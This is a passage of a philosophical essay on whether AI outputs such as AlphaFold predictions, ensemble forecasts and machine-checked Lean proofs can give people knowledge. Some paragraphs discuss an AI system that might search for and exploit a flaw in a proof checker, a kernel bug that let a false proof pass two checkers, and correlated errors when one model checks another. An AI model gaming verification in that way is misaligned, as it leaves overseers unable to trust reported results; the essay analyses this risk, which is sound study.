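Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that scientists may rely on an opaque computation if tests show that it consistently gives reliable results. Koskinen agrees that this describes what scientists do, but objects that it leaves out trust and responsibility. She also considers treating a scientist and her AI system as a single extended agent, with the scientist answerable for the whole, but doubts that this works because the scientist cannot monitor the part she does not understand.

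Jakob Ortmann has replied with a good counterexample, AlphaFold. AlphaFold is opaque, but identifiable people chose its training data, entered it in a competition whose organisers held back the correct answers, and published a confidence score with each prediction. A biologist can trust them to have done this honestly and competently. If they had secretly trained the system on the test proteins, they would have betrayed her in Baier's sense. Uwe Peters likewise argues that developers can take responsibility for opaque systems. He adds that demanding complete transparency would be asking too much, since human research also involves uncertainty.

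These replies seem right about the main point. Koskinen argues that nobody can answer for the system because nobody understands every relevant step. But people often answer for things they understand only in part. A doctor can responsibly prescribe a drug whose mechanism nobody knows, if trials have shown what it does. She answers for her judgement of the trials and of the patient.

Part of Koskinen's worry still holds. A system that reads medical scans may miss more tumours in one group of patients than in another, even though no one decided that it should. Someone can be responsible for testing for this, but only if someone thinks to test for it. Her argument also applies only when scientists use an opaque system to justify a claim. She agrees with Duede that opacity does no harm when a system only suggests ideas.

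### Learning from a source that does not know

Responsible developers may give a user reasons to trust an AI system, but they don't usually know the particular thing she learns from it. If the system doesn't know it either, it can seem mysterious how the user could. Many philosophers have thought that a speaker can't pass on knowledge by testimony unless she has it herself.

Lackey's creationist teacher, Stella, is the best-known counterexample. Stella teaches her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus* because she thinks she has a duty to teach what the evidence supports. The pupils seem to know this, although she does not believe it. Lackey concludes that testimony can give listeners knowledge the speaker lacks, provided the speaker's words are reliable.

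A defender of the bucket chain can point out that biologists know about *Homo erectus*, and that Stella passes their knowledge along without believing it herself. The same could be true in Leo's case, since pharmacologists have long known about warfarin and ibuprofen. But this defense doesn't cover a new AlphaFold prediction, because nobody knew the structure beforehand.

Iizuka retells an example by Peter Graham in which there is no earlier knower. Alan comes from another planet and speaks a language just like English, except that the colour words are swapped. He also has lenses in his eyes that invert colours, though he doesn't know it. The sky looks yellow to him, and his word for yellow is "blue", so he says "The sky is blue". Someone who could not see the sky could apparently learn its colour from him, even though he believes it is yellow.

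Alan's two errors cancel out every time, so a listener who relied on him for a year would keep getting colours right, even though the cancellation may seem lucky, as in one of Gettier's stories. AlphaFold's accuracy is even less of a coincidence, because its developers trained it on known structures. People also learn the temperature from a thermometer, which has no knowledge, and nobody finds this mysterious.

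Lackey herself would not call this testimony when the source is a machine. She holds that testimony comes only from persons, who have intentions, desires and goals. Wheeler asks why having these should matter if a speaker can testify without even believing what she says. Whether Leo learned about the bleeding by testimony depends on the answer, but he could know about it either way.

A hearer can therefore gain knowledge from a source that lacks it, although the source is then not passing knowledge on. In Leo's case, other people already had the knowledge, but a biologist who reads AlphaFold's entry for the malaria protein would be the first to know its shape, provided that AlphaFold's track record is good enough to justify her belief.

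## When a reliable process can justify belief in a machine's output

The biologist who reads AlphaFold's entry for the malaria protein cannot follow how the system reached its result, and no laboratory has measured the structure. If her belief about the structure is justified, it must be because AlphaFold is reliable. Reliabilists therefore have to explain what makes a computer program reliable and for which of its outputs.

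### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, developed a version of reliabilism for computer simulations, which they call computational reliabilism. A simulation of an epidemic may go through far more steps than anyone could check in a lifetime. If believing its results required checking every step, nobody could be justified in believing them. Durán and Formanek drop that requirement and adapt Goldman's theory:

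If S's believing *p* at time *t* results from *m*, then S's belief in *p* at *t* is justified,

where *p* is a claim about the results of a simulation and *m* is a reliable simulation, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They borrow Goldman's comparison with an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, but a lucky cup from a bad machine does not.

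They then describe four sources of reliability:

- Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve, and validation compares its results with measurements of the world.
- Robustness analysis compares different models of the same thing. Marco Ajelli and colleagues simulated an epidemic in Italy with one model that followed individual people and another that followed whole populations connected by travel. The models agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, so the timing was probably not a quirk of either one.
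- A history of successes and failures shows programmers which techniques to reuse and which to drop.
- Experts choose the assumptions and notice when a result is outside the range they would expect. Durán and Formanek consider this a weak source on its own, because an expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic.

*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the indicators of reliability into three types. The first is technical performance, such as accuracy and data quality. The second is how well the system incorporates scientific knowledge, and the third is how its results fare when other scientists debate and test them.

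His main example is BenevolentAI, a system that researchers used to search for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19. It suggested baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Its search method had a good track record and drew on known relations between genes, diseases and drugs. After the suggestion became public, other researchers warned that baricitinib could weaken patients' defences against viruses such as herpes. Their criticism showed that the drug was less suitable for people with weak immune systems.

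Some of these indicators make a system more reliable, while others only provide evidence of its reliability. If verification uncovers a bug and a programmer fixes it, the program improves. Comparing the finished program's output with measurements doesn't change the program, but it helps people judge how far to trust it. The student who believes the malaria entry without having heard of AlphaFold's record benefits from every bug the developers fixed, but she doesn't have the evidence from their tests.

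Traditional reliabilists think her justification does not depend on whether she or anyone else has that evidence. Durán and Formanek agree that someone who uses a reliable simulation need not first justify the method. But they add that a researcher who considers a verification procedure reliable must be able to give reasons for thinking so. Those reasons may need further reasons, and Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where the chain ends. Their requirement makes sense for people who build and certify programs. If it were a condition on every user's knowledge, it would bring back the problem Durán and Formanek set out to solve, because no user could complete the chain.

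### Why a good record is not enough

Duede calls it "brute inductivism" to infer that a system is reliable merely because it has been right before. Durán discusses a face classifier that shows the danger. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photos to distinguish criminals from other people. It scored an AUC of 0.954, which means it ranked a photo of a criminal above a photo of someone else about 95 per cent of the time. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggested that it had not simply memorised the photos. Wu and Zhang announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

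Durán thinks this network's output could not justify anyone in believing that a man is a criminal. Whether someone is a criminal depends on laws, courts and social circumstances, and the network included no knowledge of these.

A chemist whose dreams kept turning out right would deserve some trust even without a theory, so the lack of one is not decisive by itself. The bigger problem is that the network's record covers only one collection of photos. Roughly two in five showed people who were wanted by the police or had been convicted, a much higher proportion than in an ordinary crowd. If the two groups of photos came from different sources, the network could also have learned to recognise the source. Knowledge of crime and photography helps people judge whether the network would keep succeeding elsewhere.

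Durán can accept this because he takes reliability to be a propensity to give true outputs across an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not yet come up, rather than just a good record. Rathkopf answers the charge of brute inductivism similarly, arguing that past success is a reason to expect future success only if the new conditions resemble the tested ones in the ways that affect performance. People need to know something about the subject to tell which similarities matter.

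### Choosing the range of cases

The malaria prediction belongs to many groups, and each may have a different success rate. It is an AlphaFold prediction, an AlphaFold prediction with very high confidence, and a prediction for a protein from a parasite. If the group contains only this one prediction, the rate is either 100 per cent or zero. Epistemologists call the problem of choosing the right group the generality problem, and it is closely related to the reference class problem in statistics. Until someone solves it, reliabilism doesn't give a definite answer about whether the biologist's belief is justified.

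Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, acknowledge that computational reliabilism does not by itself determine the cases in which a system is reliable. They describe a neural network that replaced part of a climate model. It was very accurate in tests but failed when sea-surface temperatures rose by more than 4°C, because its training data had included nothing so warm. This is a serious limitation in a tool for studying climate change.

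AlphaFold 2 has had less trouble of this kind, partly because biologists already had an almost complete library of the shapes of single protein domains, the parts of proteins that fold as units. A new protein is therefore rarely very different from the training data. Even so, AlphaFold 2 can accurately predict the fold of a haemoglobin chain that would never exist in nature without haem, the iron-containing molecule it holds.

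*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) proposes tying indicators of reliability to particular conditions. A face-recognition system may be reliable for uncovered faces, but its users should suspend judgement when people wear masks, just as someone who can recognise a barn on a clear day should suspend judgement in fog. This works only if users notice that conditions have changed. A mask is easy to see, but a protein's sequence may not show that the protein is unlike those used to test the system.

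Reichenbach advised basing a probability on the narrowest group for which there are reliable statistics, and this works fairly well here. The prediction for the smaller malaria protein belongs with other predictions that have very high confidence scores, and the one for the larger protein, PfEMP1, with others that have low scores. A success rate for all AlphaFold predictions would be too low for the first and too high for the second.

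### Knowing how a system fails

Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, raises three problems for the theory. The first is whether the indicators can pass their credibility on to a system, and the second is whether anyone can judge a system's reliability without considering its internal features. The third, as Rathkopf explains it, is that rigorous science requires people to know how and why a model fails. They usually cannot know this about a deep neural network, because they cannot trace an error to a particular step in the computation. Computational reliabilists must therefore either study the network's inner workings, and face the problem of opacity after all, or admit that their assessments are too weak for rigorous science.

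Alvarado's *AI as an Epistemic Technology* (2023) also warns that good reasons to trust a method do not automatically apply to a new technology derived from it. Durán's example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after its first launch, illustrates this. Its engineers had reused software that had worked well on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5's horizontal velocity was too large a number for the space the software had set aside for it.

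The same caution applies to AlphaFold. AlphaFold 2's record is not enough to establish that AlphaFold 3 is reliable, because AlphaFold 3 builds structures in a new way and makes a kind of error that its developers had to find new ways to control.

Rathkopf replies to Alvarado that people should assess the whole workflow, which includes the model and everything that checks, selects or qualifies its outputs before anyone relies on them. A workflow can be reliable even if its model often makes mistakes. To build one, researchers need to know when errors tend to occur and to understand the subject well enough to catch them or limit the damage, but they do not need to trace each error to its cause.

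### AlphaFold's confidence scores

AlphaFold 2 produced a single estimate of where each atom should be. AlphaFold 3 uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into a plausible structure by removing the noise in stages. It can generate many different structures for the same protein, and some of them contain hallucinations. Rathkopf defines a hallucination as an output that misrepresents its subject by accident, because of an error in the model's generating process rather than in its training data or input. He thinks such models will always produce some hallucinations. There are about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences of 100 amino acids, so any training data will leave out most of them.

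Disordered regions, the stretches of a protein that have no stable shape, are a particular problem because AlphaFold 3 can depict them as compact folds. Its developers tried to prevent this by adding structures predicted by an earlier system, AlphaFold-Multimer, to the training data, because that system depicts disordered regions as long, loose loops. These hallucinations became much less common but did not disappear.

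The developers therefore also built in a filter. AlphaFold 3 generates many candidate structures, ranks them and gives the user the top-ranked one. The ranking depends partly on a separate component of the network, which the developers trained to predict how far a candidate is from the structure an experiment would find. Candidates rank lower if atoms from different chains overlap, and higher if they leave more of the protein exposed to its surroundings, because disordered regions are usually exposed.

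Even the best candidate structure may be accurate in one place and wrong in another. AlphaFold 3 therefore gives each atom a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how accurate the structure is around that atom. A score above 90 indicates very high confidence. Users can use these scores to decide which parts of the structure to rely on, although the scores do not remove any errors.

The confidence score is itself a prediction, so it needs its own evidence. The developers found that the ranking picked more accurate structures when it had more candidates to choose from. They also tested the scores on proteins outside the training data, and low scores identified disordered regions. Still, the confidence scores and the structures come from the same network, so a mistake at an early stage could affect both. The penalty for overlapping atoms guards against this better because it comes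 from chemistry, not from training.

Rathkopf's reply to Alvarado works well for this case. The developers did not know which internal step produced a false fold. But because biologists had already studied disordered proteins, they knew where false folds tended to occur and how they differed from real disordered regions. Rathkopf accepts that a reliable workflow may be impossible to build in a field without such knowledge. In such a field, knowing why a model fails might be the only way to predict where it will fail, so Alvarado's demand would be reasonable.

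### A forecast made of 512 forecasts

Small differences in today's weather can lead to very different weather two weeks later, so forecasters usually run many forecasts from slightly different starting points, called an ensemble. Running a physics-based model hundreds of times takes a lot of computing power. SEEDS, a system described by Lizao Li and colleagues in 2024, takes a few physics-based forecasts and uses a diffusion model to generate many more. A typical ensemble has 512 members, each a complete map of the world's weather at a future date.

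Each member represents one way the weather might turn out, so it is not wrong just because something else happens. But it is a hallucination if it shows physically impossible weather. For example, warm air is lighter than cold air, so a column of warm air must be taller to produce the same drop in pressure. A member could give a temperature and a height that are each plausible but cannot both be true. Li and colleagues ran some checks for such problems but could not rule them out.

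SEEDS limits the harm from hallucinations by combining all its members, rather than filtering out suspicious ones as AlphaFold 3 does. If five of the 512 members are nonsense, they can change the proportion that predict rain by at most one percentage point. But if 100 members wrongly predict rain for the same reason, the proportion could be almost 20 points too high. An ensemble can therefore tolerate hallucinations as long as they are rare and do not all shift the forecast in the same direction.

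If 30 of 100 members predict rain, the chance of rain is not automatically 30 per cent. The members come from choices that the modellers made and are not random samples of possible futures. Li and colleagues therefore corrected the forecasts for bias and compared them with weather data that they had held back. One of the measures they used was the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²,

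where *N* is the number of forecasts, *pᵢ* is the forecast probability, and *oᵢ* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of a set of days. Someone who forecasts a 30 per cent chance every day scores 0.21, while someone who forecasts 90 per cent every day scores 0.57.

A user of a well-tested ensemble forecast can be justified in believing that there is a 30 per cent chance of rain, but that does not justify her in believing that it will stay dry. Such a workflow is reliable partly because it leads people to believe the more modest claim about probability.

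### A thousand hypotheses

Filtering works less well than it seems to when most of the original outputs are wrong. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 compounds that might kill the malaria parasite, and 20 of them really do. A laboratory test passes 90 per cent of the compounds that work and 5 per cent of those that don't. On average, 18 of the 20 good compounds will pass, along with 49 of the 980 bad ones. The probability that a compound works, given that it passed, is

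18 / (18 + 49) ≈ 0.27.

The test gives the right result for 949 of the 1,000 compounds, or about 95 per cent, but someone who believed that every compound that passed worked would be wrong nearly three times out of four. The reliability of her beliefs depends on the AI system as well as the test. If 200 of the 1,000 compounds had worked, the same test would have passed 180 that worked and 40 that didn't, and her beliefs would have been right 82 per cent of the time. The example supports Rathkopf's view that people should assess the whole workflow.

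Suppose the laboratory gives the 67 survivors a second test with the same rates. If its errors are independent of the first test's errors, about 16.2 good compounds and 2.45 bad ones will remain on average. A compound that passes both tests then has an 87 per cent chance of working.

But the tests may share a source of error. Perhaps both use a dye to detect dead parasites, and some useless compounds glow in the same colour and so pass both tests. The table shows the results if the second test still passes 90 per cent of the good compounds and 5 per cent of the other useless ones.

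| Bad compounds certain to pass both tests | Good compounds left | Bad compounds left | Chance that a survivor works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.2 | 2.45 | 87% |
| 5 | 16.2 | 7.2 | 69% |
| 20 | 16.2 | 21.45 | 43% |
| 49 | 16.2 | 49 | 25% |

Five such compounds are enough to reduce the chance from 87 to 69 per cent. If all 49 bad compounds pass again, the second test makes matters slightly worse, because it removes only good compounds. The same problem arises when a researcher asks one language model to check another's hypotheses, if both were trained on much the same texts. A biologist who counts two such approvals as independent evidence will be far too confident.

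### The lottery problem

*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* compares relying on AlphaFold's success rate to believing that one's ticket in a million-ticket lottery will lose. The ticket's owner does not know before the draw that she will lose. A reliabilist can say that her belief is justified because such beliefs are nearly always true, but knowledge then seems to require something more.

A higher probability would not solve the problem. Suppose that after the draw she reads in a newspaper that another number won. She now seems to know that she lost, even though newspapers probably misprint numbers more than once in a million times. The newspaper's report depends on the draw, so if her ticket had won, the newspaper would very probably have printed her number. Before the draw, she would have expected to lose even if her ticket was going to win.

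AlphaFold is usually more like the newspaper, because its prediction depends on the particular protein's sequence. But suppose a simpler system drew every region of every protein as a compact fold, and 95 per cent of regions were compact. Its users would be right 95 per cent of the time, but they would have believed the same thing if a region had been disordered. They would be in much the same position as the ticket holder. Confidence scores help because a disordered region would probably have received a low score. The scores therefore make users right more often and make their beliefs depend more closely on the facts.

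The problem recurs when someone combines many predictions. If 1,000 predictions each have a 99 per cent chance of being right, and their errors are independent, about ten will be wrong. The chance that all are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. A biologist might know many of the structures individually, but she should not conclude that the whole set is correct. A careful defender of AI-based knowledge therefore has to deny that someone who is justified in believing each of many claims is always justified in believing that they are all true.

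### Rare but serious errors

The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that some errors matter even when they are rare. Durán gives the example of a face-recognition system that almost always identifies suspects correctly but once picks out an innocent person. The mistake barely lowers the system's success rate, but Humphreys thought that such an error could be reason enough to stop treating the system as a source of knowledge.

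Durán replies that people should first find out what kind of error occurred. If they run the system again under similar conditions and the error disappears, it may have been bad luck. If it recurs, there is probably a systematic fault, and they should look for an indicator of reliability that is unsuitable or missing. He gives the example of NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of drug misuse. It wrongly flagged a patient because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. The system's tests had not accounted for pets. Doctors could have caught the error by checking her medical history.

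How serious an error is doesn't determine how much it reveals about a system. Accusing an innocent person does terrible harm, which is a reason to require stronger evidence before an arrest, but that harm alone does not make the system's other identifications less likely to be true. Durán and Jongsma (2021) make a similar point about medicine in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, where they hold that a doctor's justified belief in a system's result is not enough to justify acting on it.

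A bizarre error is different because it may be evidence that the system works in a way nobody expected. For example, when image classifiers mistook a printed patch for a toaster, people learned that the classifiers' earlier success did not depend on seeing objects as people do. Pedersen (2025), in *AI as a pathway to knowledge?*, argues that knowledge from AI requires truth, reliability and a further condition that keeps people from basing beliefs on highly inaccurate outputs. AlphaFold's filter screens out some such outputs, though it is hard to say in general how inaccurate is too inaccurate.

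### Knowing without knowing that the source is reliable

Rathkopf concludes that a user can gain knowledge through a reliable workflow without knowing that it is reliable. If he is right, the student who has never heard of AlphaFold's record can know the malaria protein's shape. That would contradict the candidate view if "good grounds" means either reasons for the claim itself or reasons to trust the source, because she has no data on the protein and knows nothing of AlphaFold's tests.

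He argues that a stricter requirement would conflict with the basic idea of externalism. If a person had to know that her source was reliable before she could know anything from it, she would also need to know that her evidence of its reliability was reliable, and so on.

*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* appears to disagree. It argues that people with a stake in a computational system cannot responsibly assume its results are correct without assessing whether the system is trustworthy, because a mistake could have serious moral and legal consequences. But a person can know something even if she came to believe it irresponsibly. Leo might learn from a reliable source that ibuprofen is dangerous for him, even if he was careless not to check that the source was reliable. An engineer who approves a bridge because of a simulation should know how well the simulation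 has performed, but it doesn't follow that everyone needs such evidence to gain knowledge from its result.

AlphaFold's filter works automatically, but its confidence scores protect only users who pay attention to them. Suppose one student believes every structure in the database, and another believes only those with very high scores. Both believe the entry for the smaller malaria protein. The second student's way of forming beliefs is much more reliable, because she would not have believed the PfEMP1 prediction. She does not need to know that anyone has tested the scores, but she does have to respond to them. A reliabilist must therefore count the user's own judgement as part of the process.

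### BonJour's clairvoyant

Internalists have a well-known objection to the idea that a reliable process can justify a belief even when the believer doesn't know the process is reliable. In 1980, Laurence BonJour imagined a man named Norman who has a completely reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it or that such a power is possible. Norman's clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York. BonJour thought this belief was unjustified because, from Norman's own point of view, it is no better than a hunch.

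Goldman replied that Norman should have been suspicious, because he had good reason to doubt that people can learn where the president is by clairvoyance and would have given up his belief if he had thought about it. On this view, a reliable process does not justify a belief if the believer ignores good reasons to doubt the process. Goldman can therefore agree that Norman's belief is unjustified without requiring everyone to have evidence that their sources are reliable.

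The objection does apply to some users of AI. Suppose Omar finds an unlabelled program on an old computer. He enters a protein sequence, sees a structure and believes that it is correct, although he has no idea what the program does. The program is a copy of AlphaFold. Omar's position is much like Norman's, and it seems odd to say that he knows the structure. Goldman's reply also works less well here, because Omar has no particular reason to think that programs cannot predict protein structures. A reliabilist could say that Omar's real method is to believe whatever an unknown program displays, which is very unreliable. But this answer depends on how broadly we describe the process, so it raises the generality problem again.

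Leo's case is closer to Norman's in another way. If he knows that chatbots often invent medical information but ignores this, he has a reason for doubt that may undermine his belief even if his own chatbot is very accurate. To remove that reason, developers have to improve the chatbot and also give Leo some way to learn that the doubt no longer applies.

The student with the malaria entry is better off than Omar, Leo or Norman. She may not know AlphaFold's record, but she knows that she is reading a scientific database run by a respected institute, and that scientists use such databases. These are modest reasons to trust the database, and she has no special reason to doubt it. BonJour's objection therefore gives the candidate view some support, since it suggests that a user needs at least a rough idea of what kind of source she is relying on, but it does not show that she needs to know about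 AlphaFold's test results.

But her modest reasons cannot fully explain how she knows. A convincing copy of the website, filled with invented structures, would give her the same reasons. She would be just as reasonable in believing what it displayed, but if an invented structure happened to be correct, she would be right only by luck.

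## Machine-checked proofs that no one has read or understood

Anyone who believes an AlphaFold prediction has to rely on AlphaFold's record. A mathematical proof contains the reasons for its conclusion, so a reader who can follow it doesn't need to know who wrote it or how often that author has been wrong. But computers can produce proofs that are too long for anyone to follow, and philosophers have argued about such proofs since the 1970s.

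### The four-colour theorem

Four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a common border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved this in 1976. If it were false, there would be a smallest map that needs five colours, and they showed that this map would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions. For each arrangement, a computer established that any map containing it has a smaller counterpart that is at least as hard to colour. So there can be no smallest map that needs five colours, and therefore no map that needs five. The computer ran for more than a thousand hours, and nobody could repeat its work by hand.

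Philosophers have usually taken mathematics as the best example of a priori knowledge, which does not rest on sense experience. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the four-colour theorem is an exception. A proof should be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it, and nobody had surveyed the part done by computer. Tymoczko imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician, Simon, whose colleagues come to accept theorems because he says he has checked them. They may have excellent evidence that Simon is reliable, but that evidence is not a proof. Evidence that a computer works properly comes from engineering and past performance, so Tymoczko concluded that knowledge of the theorem is partly empirical.

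Tyler Burge replied in the 1990s that someone can rely on a computer and still know a theorem a priori. He argued that a mathematician who reaches page 40 of a proof relies on her memory of what she established on page 3, but her reasoning does not include the premise that her memory is good. Memory only keeps the earlier result available. Burge thought that accepting what others tell us can work the same way. In his view, people are entitled to accept an intelligible message that is presented as true unless they have reason to doubt it, and they can have this entitlement without being able to explain it. He extended this view to computers, holding that a mathematician has to look at the screen to receive the result, but that what she sees there is not her reason for believing the theorem.

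Burge's entitlement lasts only while there is no reason for doubt, and with AI-written proofs there often is one. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as proofs designed to deceive, and recommends the strictest checks for both. Someone who accepts such a proof needs evidence that the checks worked. Burge could answer that this evidence only removes a doubt, and that the belief still rests on the a priori entitlement. But if a mathematician would have no right to her belief without the evidence, the belief seems to rest partly on it. Tymoczko's description fits current practice better, though empirical grounds can still be extremely strong.

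In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a version of the four-colour proof in a formal language called Coq. People could then rely on a general proof checker, which had been used on many other theorems, instead of having to trust Appel and Haken's specially written programs.

### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about the zeta function. When the real part of *s* is greater than 1, the function is the sum

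ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

and mathematicians extend it to all other complex numbers except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. This matters because the positions of the zeros determine how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that it consisted of 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of Lean. At ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, it would take about 16 years to read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

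A formal proof can be checked quickly because checking it requires no insight. In Lean, a proof is a long expression made from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems. A program called the kernel checks that each step follows one of a fixed set of rules. To check that 2 + 2 = 4, for example, it replaces "2", "4" and "+" with their definitions and finds that the two sides are the same. If a step breaks a rule, the kernel rejects the proof, whether a person or a language model wrote the step.

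This makes Claude's own record almost irrelevant. When most of the compounds an AI system proposes are useless, a laboratory test with a 5 per cent error rate can let through more bad compounds than good ones. A proof checker makes far fewer errors. Suppose only one in a million attempted proofs is valid, and the checker wrongly accepts one invalid proof in a billion. A million attempts will then include one valid proof and, on average, 0.001 invalid ones that pass, so an accepted proof is valid about 99.9 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that invalid proofs pass only by chance, so it would not hold for an AI system that was searching for a flaw in the checker.

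### Whether the statement is the right one

A mathematician who accepts the result relies first of all on the formal statement. Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that it is the statement people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives the example of a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

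for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*.

It looks right, but in Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is therefore false.

A mistake like this one would soon be noticed, since nobody could prove the statement. A true statement that is weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of the 290 cases with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its headline theorem in Lean is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily have been misled.

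Some statements are also hard to read. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what its statement means, and Xena reports having met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the classification's exceptional cases. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. Most slips would have made the statement false, but a slip could have left it true but different from the intended theorem.

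The Riemann hypothesis is a much better case. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already described a formal statement of it in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the two-line definition. In words, if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is not −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The condition *s* ≠ 1 is there because Lean gives every function a value everywhere, even where mathematicians leave it undefined. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement. But only people who knew what Riemann meant could judge whether this definition, together with Mathlib's definition of ζ, captured it.

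### Axioms and checkers

Every proof depends on axioms, which are assumed without proof. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, which would expose a gap that the author had filled with an extra assumption. For the Riemann proof, it lists Lean's three standard axioms. The first lets mathematicians treat two statements as equal if each implies the other, the second concerns treating equivalent objects as a single object, and the third lets mathematicians choose an object of some kind once they know one exists. No program can settle whether these axioms are acceptable, but nearly all mathematicians accept the same principles in their ordinary work.

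The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof, produced with the help of AI, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted the disproof, although it was invalid. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Someone could use this gap to prove a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. Lean's developers fixed the bug an hour after it was reported.

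An independent checker called nanoda had accepted the false proof too. The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson discusses this failure in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on the blog Machine Logic. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and he compares such checkers to a spare car that breaks down along with the first. De Moura, who created Lean, replies that the proof had to exploit two unrelated bugs, and that nanoda's was already fixed in the newest version. He is right that two checkers are harder to fool than one, but their error rates shouldn't be multiplied as if they failed independently, because the false proof was built to get past both.

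Mathematicians therefore wanted a checker with its own proof of correctness. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one such checker, con-leche, which Claude wrote under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. Claude also proved that whatever con-leche accepts is consistent if set theory is consistent. A bug in the compiler, which turns code into a runnable program, could still cause a wrong answer. Breitner guarded against this by having AI translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proving that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method.

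Claude helped write both the Riemann proof and con-leche, a program that checked it, so the two might share a source of error, as when one language model checks another. However, people who use con-leche don't have to trust Claude's judgement that it is correct, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof of its correctness. Checkers written by several people outside the Lean project also accepted the Riemann proof. Breitner (2026) adds in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. That is reassuring, but it would be weak evidence without the checkers.

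If the Riemann proof exploited an unknown bug, the hypothesis could still be true. Mathematicians would then have a true belief and excellent grounds for it, but they would be right by luck, like Gettier's Smith.

### Machines and reports

A computer's memory can fail, and a single wrong bit could in principle turn a rejection into an acceptance. The best protection is to run the check again on other machines. Dozens of people reported that they had compiled Alpöge's files without errors and obtained the same exported proof. Some of the checks are also quick. Sutherland reports that con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds, and nanoda about 28 minutes, on a server running many calculations at once.

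Not everyone has a computer with enough memory to check a very long proof. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He refused to make any claim about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory. Anyone less determined would have had to take the company's word for it.

Most people who believe the Riemann hypothesis because of this proof have checked nothing themselves. They rely on ordinary testimony, which Rubinstein, Sutherland and others posted on their websites. These reports take some skill to interpret. An older version of con-leche could not handle one kind of definition in the proof, so it returned no verdict, and Sutherland had to explain that this was not a rejection. Another checker reached its time limit on five files and accepted them when he raised the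 limit. Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, so AI did much of this work too. They also published their logs and instructions for repeating the checks, so a false report would have been easy to expose and would have put their reputations at risk.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a much shorter version of the proof, about 76,000 lines long. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted it. At ten seconds a line, someone could read it in less than a month of eight-hour days, not counting the parts of Mathlib it depends on. The proof may therefore be surveyable in Tymoczko's sense after all, though a person can check every line of a proof without seeing why the theorem is true.

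### A proof that people have understood

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced an AI proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed it in 2009 while studying what quantum computers can do. It concerns a polynomial *p* of degree *d* that takes a string of bits and gives a number between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit measures how much *p* tends to change when someone flips that bit. The conjecture is that if *p* varies by a reasonable amount, some bit must have a reasonably large influence. In the new proof, the lower bound on that influence is about 1/*d*⁶.

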